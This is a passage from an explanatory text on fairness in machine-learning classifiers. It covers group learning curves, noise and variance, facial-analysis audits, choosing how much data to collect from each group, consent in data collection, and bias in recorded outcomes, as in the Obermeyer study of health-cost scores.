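This argument is strongest for overall error. If the company cares about false negative rates, it can lower the decision threshold for group B and reject fewer qualified applicants from that group. The total number of errors goes up because the screener also selects more unqualified people, so its predictions are worse by Chen and colleagues' standard. A company that thinks rejecting a good candidate is the more serious mistake could reasonably disagree, though using different thresholds for different groups carries the legal risk described earlier.

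### Group learning curves

To estimate what more data would achieve, a tester can draw a learning curve for each group, a graph of its error against the number of training cases. Chen and colleagues assume that, once there are enough cases, the curve follows a power law:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training cases from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows; α sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. It consists of noise and any statistical bias that more data doesn't remove.

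Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5 for both groups, so the first term is 1/√n. Group A has 10,000 cases and a floor of 10%, so its error is 1% + 10% = 11%. Group B has 400 cases and a floor of 12%, so its error is 5% + 12% = 17%.

| Cases from group B | Error in group A | Error in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 11% | 17% | 6 points |
| 1,600 | 11% | 14.5% | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 11% | 13% | 2 points |

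The first 1,200 additional people close 2.5 points of the gap, while the next 8,400 close only 1.5. After that, the gap stays at 2 points if the company keeps adding equal numbers from both groups. Adding people only from group B could close at most one more point, because group A's remaining variance would still contribute to its error.

More data can also open a gap. Suppose group A's error is 1/√n + 5% and group B's is 0.5/√n + 10%. With 100 cases from each group, both errors are 15%, so a test shows no gap. With 10,000 from each, the errors are 6% and 10.5%. Chen and colleagues show that two such curves can cross twice, so a gap can disappear and come back as the data grow.

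A tester can fit the curves with existing records. The tester trains the program on random subsets of them, say 1,000 people, then 2,000, then 4,000, and measures each group's error on people outside the subset. Chen and colleagues repeated this 50 times and averaged the results.

The fitted curve is least reliable at sample sizes far larger than those tested, which is where the company most wants to use it. Suppose the tester trains on 100, 200 and 400 people from group B and measures errors of 22%, 19.1% and 17%. The curve above, with its floor of 12%, fits these results. But a curve that falls more slowly, to a floor of 8%, also fits them to within 0.2 points, far less than the margin of error in a typical test. At 10,000 people, the first curve gives an error of 13% and the second 11.2%. Collecting that much data would leave a gap of 2 points if the first curve is right and almost none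 if the second is.

The formula itself may also be wrong. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes the power law as only a good candidate. Yan, Mohr and Viering found in *LCDB 1.1* (2025) that about 14% of the learning curves in their database do not improve smoothly with more data. This was true of 3% of curves for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but 28% for a simple type of neural network.

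Treating each group's curve as separate is another simplification. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when both groups share one model, data from either group can improve predictions for both, and that limited data can hurt predictions for one group more than the other even when both have the same number of cases.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried their method on three data sets, with quite different results.

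"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" used 32,561 US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, without using sex as a variable. A random forest missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, a gap of 6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people shrank the gap by 40%. Curves fitted to the error rates at different training set sizes gave an estimated gap of about 4 points with unlimited data of the same kind.

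More data would have done practically nothing to close the gap in false positive rates in this experiment. The program wrongly marked 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of lower-earning women, and the estimated gap with unlimited data was still 8 points. Since more data would have helped with only one of the two kinds of error, a company has to choose its fairness criterion before it can work out whether data collection is worth the money.

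To decide which variables to add, Chen and colleagues looked for groups with an unusually large gap. Among executives and managers, the program missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. They suggest that the existing variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help.

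The second experiment used the notes that staff at a Boston hospital wrote during patients' first 48 hours of intensive care. From these, the program predicted which of 25,879 patients would die in hospital. Its error differed significantly across five ethnic groups. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3% of the data, compared with 71% for white patients, so the differences did not simply reflect how many examples each group had. Error fell in every group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps between groups narrowed.

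For cancer patients, however, error rates ranged from 12% among Hispanic patients to 30% among those recorded as "Other", and Chen and colleagues estimated that data from more patients would not help. They recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed medical histories. The exact rates are uncertain because the data included only 832 Hispanic patients, and far fewer with cancer.

The book reviews gave the most hopeful result. Chen and colleagues predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. The mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, was 0.36 for women's books and 0.22 for men's. The estimated floors were almost identical, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, so differences in noise seemed to contribute nothing to the gap. In a further test with a simpler model, they kept the number of reviews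 of men's books at 1,939 and gradually raised the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

That is good evidence that targeted collection can close this gap and even reverse it. The estimated floors are harder to believe, because they imply that a program trained on enough reviews could work out almost exactly how many stars a reader gave from the words alone. People who write similar reviews don't always give the same number of stars, so the true floors are probably higher and may not be equal.

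### Why noise is hard to estimate

To measure noise directly, a tester would have to find many people with identical variables and count how often their outcomes differ. The census data have 105 variables after preparation, and few people match on all of them. The tester can compare similar people instead, but their outcomes may differ because of small differences between them that a better model could learn. Chen and colleagues note that, without further assumptions about the data, no method is guaranteed to approach the true noise at any known rate as the data grow.

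They nevertheless tried three methods on the census data:

| Method | Estimated noise, men | Estimated noise, women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1% to 4% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 29% | at most 13% |

All three suggest more noise for men, but the first two ranges don't overlap. The limit of 13% for women is useless because only about 10% of the women earned more than $50,000, so a program that predicted a low income for every woman would be wrong about only those 10%. This also explains why women can have less noise and a lower overall error even though the program misses high-earning women more often. A company that wanted to equalize overall error here would therefore try to improve its predictions for men.

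More recent research has made progress in special cases. If a tester knew each person's true probability of having the outcome, they could calculate the noise by taking the smaller of that probability and one minus it, then averaging over everyone. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies how to do this when the probabilities are only approximate. For pictures, researchers can ask about 50 people what each one shows and use the share of each answer. Ushio and colleagues prove that in one such data set this makes the noise estimate too low by less than 0.3 percentage points. But that guarantee requires people to label the same pictures that the program sees. When people judged shrunken copies of pictures whose labels came from the originals, they disagreed so much that the estimated noise was higher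 than an existing program's error, although no program's error can be lower than the true noise.

A bank sees only one outcome for each borrower, so it can't measure noise by collecting many labels for the same case. It could treat a program's scores as probabilities instead, but Ushio and colleagues show that this can give a badly wrong answer even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. The calibrated program described earlier gives everyone in group B a score of 0.2, so the calculation would put the group's noise at 20% even if one more variable in the files separated qualified from unqualified people perfectly.

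Even without knowing the noise, a company can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data. It can also compare two types of model on the same variables. Noise is the same for both, so any difference in the gap that variance doesn't explain must come from statistical bias. If neither more cases nor any other model narrows the gap, noise is the most likely cause, and the company can test a new variable on a small sample before collecting it for everyone.

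### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, did much of this diagnosis for American credit scores, using the credit reports of 50 million people. By their main measure, scores predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They checked whether rejected applicants repaid other loans, such as car loans, because lenders usually don't learn whether those applicants would have repaid a mortgage.

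Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving disadvantaged groups more weight in a shared model meaningfully reduced the difference, even with advanced methods and hundreds of variables. About half of the difference came from what was in people's credit files. Many people in the disadvantaged groups had "thin" files, with few loans or only a few years of history, and a lender can't fill in those files by adding other people to the data.

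Blattner and Nelson used an economic model of mortgage lending to estimate that making scores equally informative across groups would cut the disparities in approval rates by about half. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how lenders decide, but the finding that retraining failed doesn't depend on them.

One obvious remedy is to look at the money going in and out of people's bank accounts. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) reports that adding this cash-flow data made credit predictions more accurate and gave more people access to credit. Machine learning brought larger gains, and using both brought the largest. These gains are for borrowers as a whole, whereas Blattner and Nelson asked what would narrow the difference between groups, so the two sets of findings don't conflict. FinRegLab had too little data to evaluate the effect on people with little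 or no credit history, who stand to benefit most.

### Decisions that depend on the sample

Chen and colleagues inferred the role of variance from how error fell as the data grew. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured variance directly by retraining models many times and comparing their predictions for the same person. They define self-consistency as the probability that two models trained on different samples make the same prediction for that person. It ranges from 1, when all the predictions match, down to about 0.5, when they split evenly.

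In one experiment, researchers trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of the COMPAS data. For about half of the defendants, self-consistency was below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models gave a different prediction from the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, which means that the models split almost evenly and a single model's prediction was about as informative as a coin toss. Whether one of these defendants was predicted to reoffend depended on which records happened to be in the training sample.

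This arbitrariness was almost the same across racial groups, so it contributed little to any gap between them. Because equal amounts of variance cancel out in the subtraction, a company that studies only the gap would overlook the arbitrariness, even though the people affected have reason to complain.

Variance also makes tests of a single model unreliable. Cooper and colleagues found that models trained on the same data had very different error rates for the same group, and they argue that many published findings of unfairness come from looking at only a few models. This is a fair criticism of research that compares methods, but a weaker defence for a company, because its applicants face the one model it uses.

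They also report that almost all the gaps they studied nearly vanished once they combined many models. I would treat this claim with caution, because they don't seem to calculate error rates with the usual denominator. On the same census data as Chen and colleagues, they give false negative rates of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, instead of about 45% and 39%. Dividing the missed high earners by everyone in the group, rather than by the high earners alone, would produce roughly the lower figures. It would also make the rate look low for women because fewer of them earn that much. The self-consistency results don't have this problem, because they don't use recorded outcomes.

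Combining models is still worth trying before paying for more data. The company trains many screeners on resampled records and follows the majority, which reduces variance without new cases. Cooper and colleagues add a rule that the program gives no answer when self-consistency is below a chosen level, such as 0.75, and leaves the decision to some other process. On the census data, the program would have been wrong about close to 40% of the people it left unclassified, compared with 8% of the rest. But on COMPAS, the simplest version of this rule would leave almost half of the defendants without a prediction, and a court would need another way to decide their cases.

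Some of those cases would remain uncertain with any amount of data. If half of the people with a certain record reoffend, models trained on small samples will make different predictions about them. Models trained on millions of cases might all make the same prediction, but it would still be wrong for half of those people.

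## Collecting more data: how much, from whom and with what results

When variance causes much of a gap between groups, collecting more data from the disadvantaged group should narrow it. Much of the confidence in this remedy comes from an early success with facial analysis programs.

### The Gender Shades audit and its sequel

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold programs that guess whether the person in a photograph is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested these programs on the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They built this test set because existing ones contained few people with darker skin. In one US government set, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a program could misclassify every one of them and still be right about 95% of the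 time.

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the new test set but accounted for well over half of each program's errors. Photo quality doesn't seem to explain this. The European portraits tended to be sharper, but the pattern was the same among the South African portraits alone, which were of consistently good quality and showed people of both skin types. Every South African whom Microsoft's program misclassified was a darker-skinned woman.

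Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions.

| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Darker-skinned women, 2017 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned women, 2018 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 17.0% |

Results for lighter-skinned men did not get worse, and each program's overall error fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in 2018.

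The second audit shows that companies can close a large gap within months once somebody publishes it. It is weaker evidence that new data closed the gap, because IBM and Microsoft stressed training data in their announcements but no company disclosed exactly what it had changed. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their programs may have improved too.

IBM also reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test. But it counted only predictions that its program made with at least 99% confidence, which left out many of the hard cases.

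### Face recognition since then

Face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, is a harder task than guessing someone's sex. In a study published in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested such programs on 18.27 million photographs. Depending on the program, false positives, or wrong matches between two different people, were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A false negative, or a failure to match two photographs of the same person, may only mean that somebody has to try again to unlock a phone, but a false positive in a police search can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

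Face recognition has become much more accurate since then. According to the Federation of American Scientists' report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations. But the programs still make more errors on women than on men, and more on Black people than on white people. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that these gaps persisted in NIST's latest results in September. Demographic gaps are shrinking, however, among the newest programs that estimate people's ages, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

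A program can become more accurate for every group and still make more errors for one group than another. Suppose a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10,000 in group A and one in 1,000 in group B, and a new version cuts both rates by 90%. Wrong matches are still ten times as common in group B. If police use the new version to compare one photograph with a million others from the same group, they will get about 10 wrong matches in group A and 100 in group B.

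More training data can correct only part of the difference in face recognition errors between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives can be more common in a group that has too few images in the training data. False negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or that nobody adjusts for very short or tall people, can cause a gap even if the training data are balanced.

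How people use a program also matters, because more diverse training data does not make a poor picture good evidence. FAS counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a program matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face.

### How many people to sample from each group

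A company that decides to collect more data has to choose whom to collect it from. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extend the learning curve from the previous section so that a group can also benefit from other people's data:

error in group g = σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of cases from group g, n is the total number of cases and δ_g is the floor. The first term shrinks only when the company adds cases from group g, while the second shrinks when it adds cases from any group. With a fixed budget, n doesn't change, so only the first term depends on how the company divides the cases among groups.

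Let γ_g be the group's share of the population. Rolf and colleagues prove that the average error over the whole population is lowest when each group's share of the data is

α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / [sum of the same expression over all groups]

At this split, swapping one case from group A for one from group B would no longer lower the average error. A small group gets more than its population share of the cases because each new case lowers its error more than it would for a larger group.

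Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants, the company can afford 10,000 cases, and the first term is 1/√n_g in both groups. The table shows only this part of the error.

| Cases from A and B | Group A | Group B | Average over applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 and 1,000, as in the population | 1.05% | 3.16% | 1.26% |
| 8,123 and 1,877, the lowest average | 1.11% | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 1.41% | 1.41% | 1.41% |

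Even a company that cares only about average error should make group B's share of the data almost twice its share of the population. Collecting equal numbers from each group would close this part of the gap but raise the average error.

Equal numbers of cases don't always produce equal errors, either. If group B is harder to learn about and its term is 2/√n_g, then 5,000 cases from each group leave errors of 1.4% for group A and 2.8% for group B. To equalize these errors with the same 10,000 cases, the company would have to collect 2,000 from group A and 8,000 from group B. Equalizing this part of the error doesn't remove any difference between the groups' floors.

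Rolf and colleagues varied how the training data was split between groups in five data sets, including book reviews, census incomes and photographs of skin lesions. Overall error changed little across a wide middle range of splits, but the errors of individual groups often changed considerably. A developer can therefore often help one group without losing much overall accuracy. Overall performance did worsen when a group was almost absent from the data. In the skin photographs, this happened when patients aged 55 and over made up less than about a fifth of the training set.

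The formula simplifies by assuming that the exponent p is the same for every group, which the data did not always support, and that data from other groups never do harm.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* studies how much data to collect from each of two groups that must share one linear model. Usually the company should collect more cases from a group whose variables vary more or whose errors it weighs more heavily. But it should collect similar numbers from each group if the variables predict the outcome very differently in the two groups and it has no other source of information about applicants' characteristics.

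### When a group's share makes little difference

If σ_g is zero, a group gains nothing from a larger share of the data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found groups for which this was nearly true. They took models already trained on a random part of a data set and trained them further on 11 mixes of the same total size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They did this with chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and colored handwritten digits.

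In the three real data sets, further training on only cases from a group, rather than none, raised accuracy for that group by between 0 and about 14 percentage points. A model for chest X-rays was equally accurate for old patients whether its further training included only old patients or none. But a model for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if its further training included none from that source.

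In their first tests, Alloula and colleagues found that none of the usual explanations consistently predicted which groups would benefit most from extra data. These explanations were that the group was rare in the original training data, that the model did badly on it, or that its outcomes were very one-sided.

Their own explanation is based on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image before its last step turns them into a prediction. If these numbers are similar for sick men and sick women, and for healthy men and healthy women, what the last step learns from men also works for women. If they differ by sex, the model has to learn about each group separately.

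To measure the difference, Alloula and colleagues take people with the same outcome and look for the set of representations that is most over-represented in one group. The difference between the groups' shares in that set is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that don't overlap at all. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, and only the last step changes, then

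change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Both changes are absolute values. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, a different mix of men and women can change either sex's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

Alloula and colleagues trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones, with some digits colored red and others green. Color is irrelevant to the task, and the model did about equally well on red digits whatever their share of the training data. Accuracy on digits above 5 fell sharply when the researchers cut their share, because the model needs to recognize a 7 to classify it as odd.

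In the real data sets too, performance on a group depended more on its share of the training data when the group's representations were more distinct. Alloula and colleagues then tested the measure on two large radiology models. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by type of image raised the average accuracy across groups by 2 to 3 points.

The measure is therefore a useful check before an expensive collection, but not a reason to stop collecting data from minorities. The theorem guarantees that a small distance means a small effect, but the evidence that a large distance means a large effect is mostly correlational. The experiments also moved a fixed number of cases between groups, whereas a company usually wants to add new ones. The usual estimate overstates the distance for small groups. A model can also be sensitive to the share of one ethnic group among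 non-white patients even if it is insensitive to the share of non-white patients as a whole.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

An organization that has used all its own records often adds records from another source. The new records may describe a different population, or the same entry may mean something different in them. Researchers call these differences distribution shifts.

Suppose one hospital orders a certain blood test for every patient, while another orders it only for those who look very ill. In the second hospital's records, having had the test predicts death, so a model trained on them will overestimate the risk for patients at the first. Adding those records to the first hospital's data reduces variance but introduces this error, so whether predictions improve depends on which effect is larger.

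The skin photographs came from several studies. The largest supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its lesions were benign. When Rolf and colleagues left this study out of the training data, the AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied 12 American hospitals with more than 2,000 intensive care patients each. Irene Chen had also led the 2018 study that argued for collecting more data. For each hospital, the team trained a program on data from 1,000 of its own patients. They then added data from 1,000 more, either from the same hospital or from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group.

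Adding data sometimes helped one group and hurt another. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for both white and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding more patients from the same hospital usually helped, but data from at least one other hospital typically helped more.

Tan and colleagues tested three rules for choosing a source:

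- Take the hospital where the target group makes up the largest share of patients.
- Take the hospital with the most patients from that group.
- Take the hospital whose patients from that group most resemble one's own.

None of them reliably predicted which data would help.

The program tended to be more accurate when it predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred. If 10% of a group's patients die and the program predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. In minority groups, adding data tended to raise accuracy when it narrowed this difference between the predicted and actual rates. That is partly a matter of arithmetic, because a smaller difference means fewer unavoidable errors. The difference is also hard to use for choosing a data source, because the hospital can calculate it only after obtaining the data and retraining the program.

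Tan and colleagues also used data from 200 further patients to try recalibration, which adjusts a finished program's scores to match how often the outcome occurs. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added data.

| Added data | Black patients | Other patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, data only | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
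| Best, with recalibration | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median, data only | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Median, with recalibration | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst, data only | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst, with recalibration | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

They conclude that combining well-chosen data with recalibration generally works best. That holds for white patients in every row, but the results for the two minority groups are mixed, and recalibration with badly chosen data made things worse for both. One likely reason is that in most hospitals, most of the 200 patients were white, so the adjustment mainly fitted them. A hospital that recalibrates should therefore check the result for each group.

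The failure of the three rules should also be interpreted cautiously, because some of the groups were tiny. One hospital had 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven, and a single changed prediction would shift their measured accuracy by about 15 points. With so much chance variation, a rule that works could easily look useless, but a hospital with similar numbers couldn't tell whether it was working either.

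### When there are too few people

The 12 hospitals together recorded only 306 Asian patients among 33,615. One hospital recorded three among 2,529, and at that rate it would have to admit about 843,000 patients to collect records on 1,000 Asian patients.

Rare diseases make the problem worse. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a group makes up 5% of the population, only one person in 200,000 belongs to the group and has the disease. Collecting 500 such cases would require a population of 100 million, even if doctors diagnosed every one. Specialist clinics can supply cases faster, but they tend to see the most serious ones, so a program trained on their data may miss mild cases.

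Sometimes it is easy to find people from a group but hard to get labels or outcomes for them. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays from a group but no money for radiologists to label them. An employer has to hire people and wait before it can find out how well they do, so to record outcomes for 500 more people from group B, it must first hire that many.

A limited budget goes further if the company doesn't decide in advance how many cases to collect from each group. Rolf and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can raise the lowest group's accuracy by repeatedly collecting the next cases from whichever group the program currently predicts least accurately. But if noise causes a group's low accuracy, the developer will keep spending money on cases that can't improve it.

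### Reweighting, resampling and synthetic data

Developers who can't collect data from more people often try to make better use of the data they have. One method, reweighting, counts errors in a small group more heavily during training. In an earlier example with 950 cases from group A and 50 from group B, training made a change that removed 19 errors in A and added 15 in B. If each case from group B counts 19 times, so that the groups have equal weight, the 15 added errors count as 285 and training no longer makes the change.

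Reweighting therefore stops the program from favoring the large group over the small one. But the program still learns about group B from only 50 people, and each of them, however unusual, now has 19 times the influence. In the experiments by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting helped most when a group was very scarce, and helped less than a well-chosen split of the same number of cases between groups. It had little effect on predictions of income and course completion, and it increased the error on book reviews.

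Oversampling copies records from the small group, which has much the same effect and carries the same risk that the program memorizes a few people. Undersampling drops records from the large group. With 950 cases in the large group and 50 in the small one, a balanced sample would keep only 100 of the 1,000, so undersampling makes sense only when data from the large group are abundant.

A generator of synthetic data can produce as many new cases as the developer wants. But if its only data on group B come from the same 50 people, the new cases add no information about how the rest of the group differs from them. The generator's output may smooth out some chance patterns in the sample, or it may repeat them thousands of times.

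A synthetic data generator can add useful information if it draws on knowledge from outside the original data. For example, a graphics program can show a face under different lighting because its designers know how light behaves. That could help with underexposed photographs, but there is no comparable law for how an applicant's university relates to later performance. In either case, the developer has to test the classifier on real people, because a synthetic test set would contain the same mistakes as the synthetic training data.

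### Consent and cost

Companies looking for diverse data have taken it without asking. After the *Gender Shades* audit, IBM built a data set called Diversity in Faces from photographs that Flickr users had published under Creative Commons licenses. Those licenses let others reuse a photograph, but they don't show that anyone agreed to help train face recognition, and the person in a photograph is often not the one who uploaded it.

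Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025, contains about 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from some 80 countries. The participants gave informed consent, received payment and can withdraw their pictures later.

FHIBE shows that a company can collect diverse images with consent, at least for testing, but training requires far more images. According to FAS, academic programs are often trained on collections such as MS-Celeb-1M, which holds 10 million images of about 100,000 people. At a hypothetical $10 a photograph, a collection of that size would cost $100 million. A developer can save money by adapting an existing model with a small set of images, but that model may have been trained on millions of photographs collected without consent.

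Targeted collection also puts the burden on the people earlier collections left out. Rolf and colleagues warn that it can expose them to more surveillance or bypass their consent. A Black resident who expects the police to use face recognition in her neighborhood might reasonably refuse to help make it better at recognizing her, even if that would reduce wrong matches. Payment alone doesn't answer this objection. She would also need an enforceable say in what the program may be used for.

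### When to stop

As a learning curve flattens, each further improvement costs more. In the first learning-curve example above, going from 400 cases to 800 lowers group B's error by about 1.5 percentage points, while going from 3,200 to 6,400 lowers it by only 0.5. If each case costs $50, lowering the error by one percentage point costs about $14,000 in the first step and about $310,000 in the second.

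A company can therefore collect in stages and decide after each one whether to go on:

1. Before collecting anything, choose the fairness criterion, the tolerance and the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of another batch.
2. Set aside a test set with enough people from each group.
3. Collect a small pilot batch, retrain the program several times on resampled data, and measure the gap again.
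4. Refit each group's learning curve and use it to predict the effect of the next batch.
5. Stop when the gap is within the tolerance, or when two batches in a row bring less than the minimum improvement.

The company should predict only one batch ahead, because pilot data are a poor guide to much larger collections. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres to choose the split between genres that should minimize the higher of the two error rates. On average, their split beat equal shares and population shares without raising overall error.

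But the recommended split depended on which reviews were in the pilot. In ten repetitions with 5,000 new reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 4%, while with 40,000 new reviews it ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A sensible limit is to make each new batch no larger than the data already collected.

Chance can also make a learning curve look flat when it isn't. Suppose the true error falls by 1 point, from 15% to 14%. If the company tests the old and new programs on different samples of 2,000 people, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so it could easily see no improvement. If it tests both on the same 2,000 people and the programs' predictions differ for 5% of them, the standard error is only about 0.5 points. Requiring two disappointing batches gives further protection against this mistake, and also helps when a curve levels off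 for a while and then falls again.

If the gap is still too large when the curve flattens, the company should spend the rest of its budget on new variables or a different type of model.

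## When the recorded outcomes are themselves biased

Learning curves and tests of error rates rely on the recorded outcomes. If managers have underrated qualified people from group B, these methods only measure how well a screener's predictions match the managers' ratings.

Suppose the company has records of 1,000 past employees from each group, with 500 qualified people in group A and 200 in group B. The managers rated everyone correctly except 50 of the qualified people in group B, whom they recorded as unqualified. The table compares a screener that copies the records perfectly with one that selects everyone who is actually qualified.

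| Group B | Copying screener | Accurate screener |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | 150 | 200 |
| Measured false negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| Measured false positive rate | 0% | 50 of 850 = 6% |
| Measured precision | 100% | 150 of 200 = 75% |
| True false negative rate | 50 of 200 = 25% | 0% |

The copying screener makes no errors on the test, yet it misses a quarter of the qualified people. The accurate screener scores worse, and an auditor might even call it biased because its measured precision in group A is 100%. More data would not help. With ten times as many employees, the managers would have misrated 500 of 2,000 qualified people, and the copying screener would still miss 25%.

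How much of the managers' prejudice a real model picks up depends on how well it can tell the groups apart. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took 1,112 master's program applications that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as correct, then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by the same average amount, b, and trained a model on the altered scores. The model's inputs were embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text.

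Isley and colleagues then ran a paired test, rewriting each application to look male or female. They prove that raising men's scores by b points and lowering women's by the same amount adds 2b × d to the difference between the predictions for the two versions, where d is how much the rewriting changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. Here d was 0.91, so when b was 1, the male version gained an extra 1.8 points. When b was 2.5, a policy of admitting the top 20% admitted almost no women.

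Ceccon and colleagues found the same dependence on proxies. In the two data sets with weak proxies, even the heaviest mislabelling they tried did not significantly change the gap in false negative rates.

### Medical spending as a stand-in for illness

Records can also be accurate but describe the wrong thing. Many American hospitals run programs that give patients with complex illnesses more appointments and extra attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets in. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

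The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

The score was about equally well calibrated for both groups as a prediction of costs. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

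American health care spends about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even a perfect prediction of costs would reproduce that gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

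They then trained three new models on the same patients and variables, changing only the target.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

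Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3% of scores, and that group still accounted for much of the spending. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

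Healthcare Finance News quotes a reply, apparently from the manufacturer, calling the researchers' conclusions misleading because hospitals should combine the cost model with other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Obermeyer and colleagues had checked what doctors did and found that 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores. The share would have been 26.9% if the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, so the doctors corrected only a small part of the problem.

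The new target can also be biased, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. People who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

### Outcomes known only for the people selected

Employers and banks can observe job performance or loan repayment only for the applicants they accept. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies in which tests on approved borrowers systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair a lending program was for all applicants.

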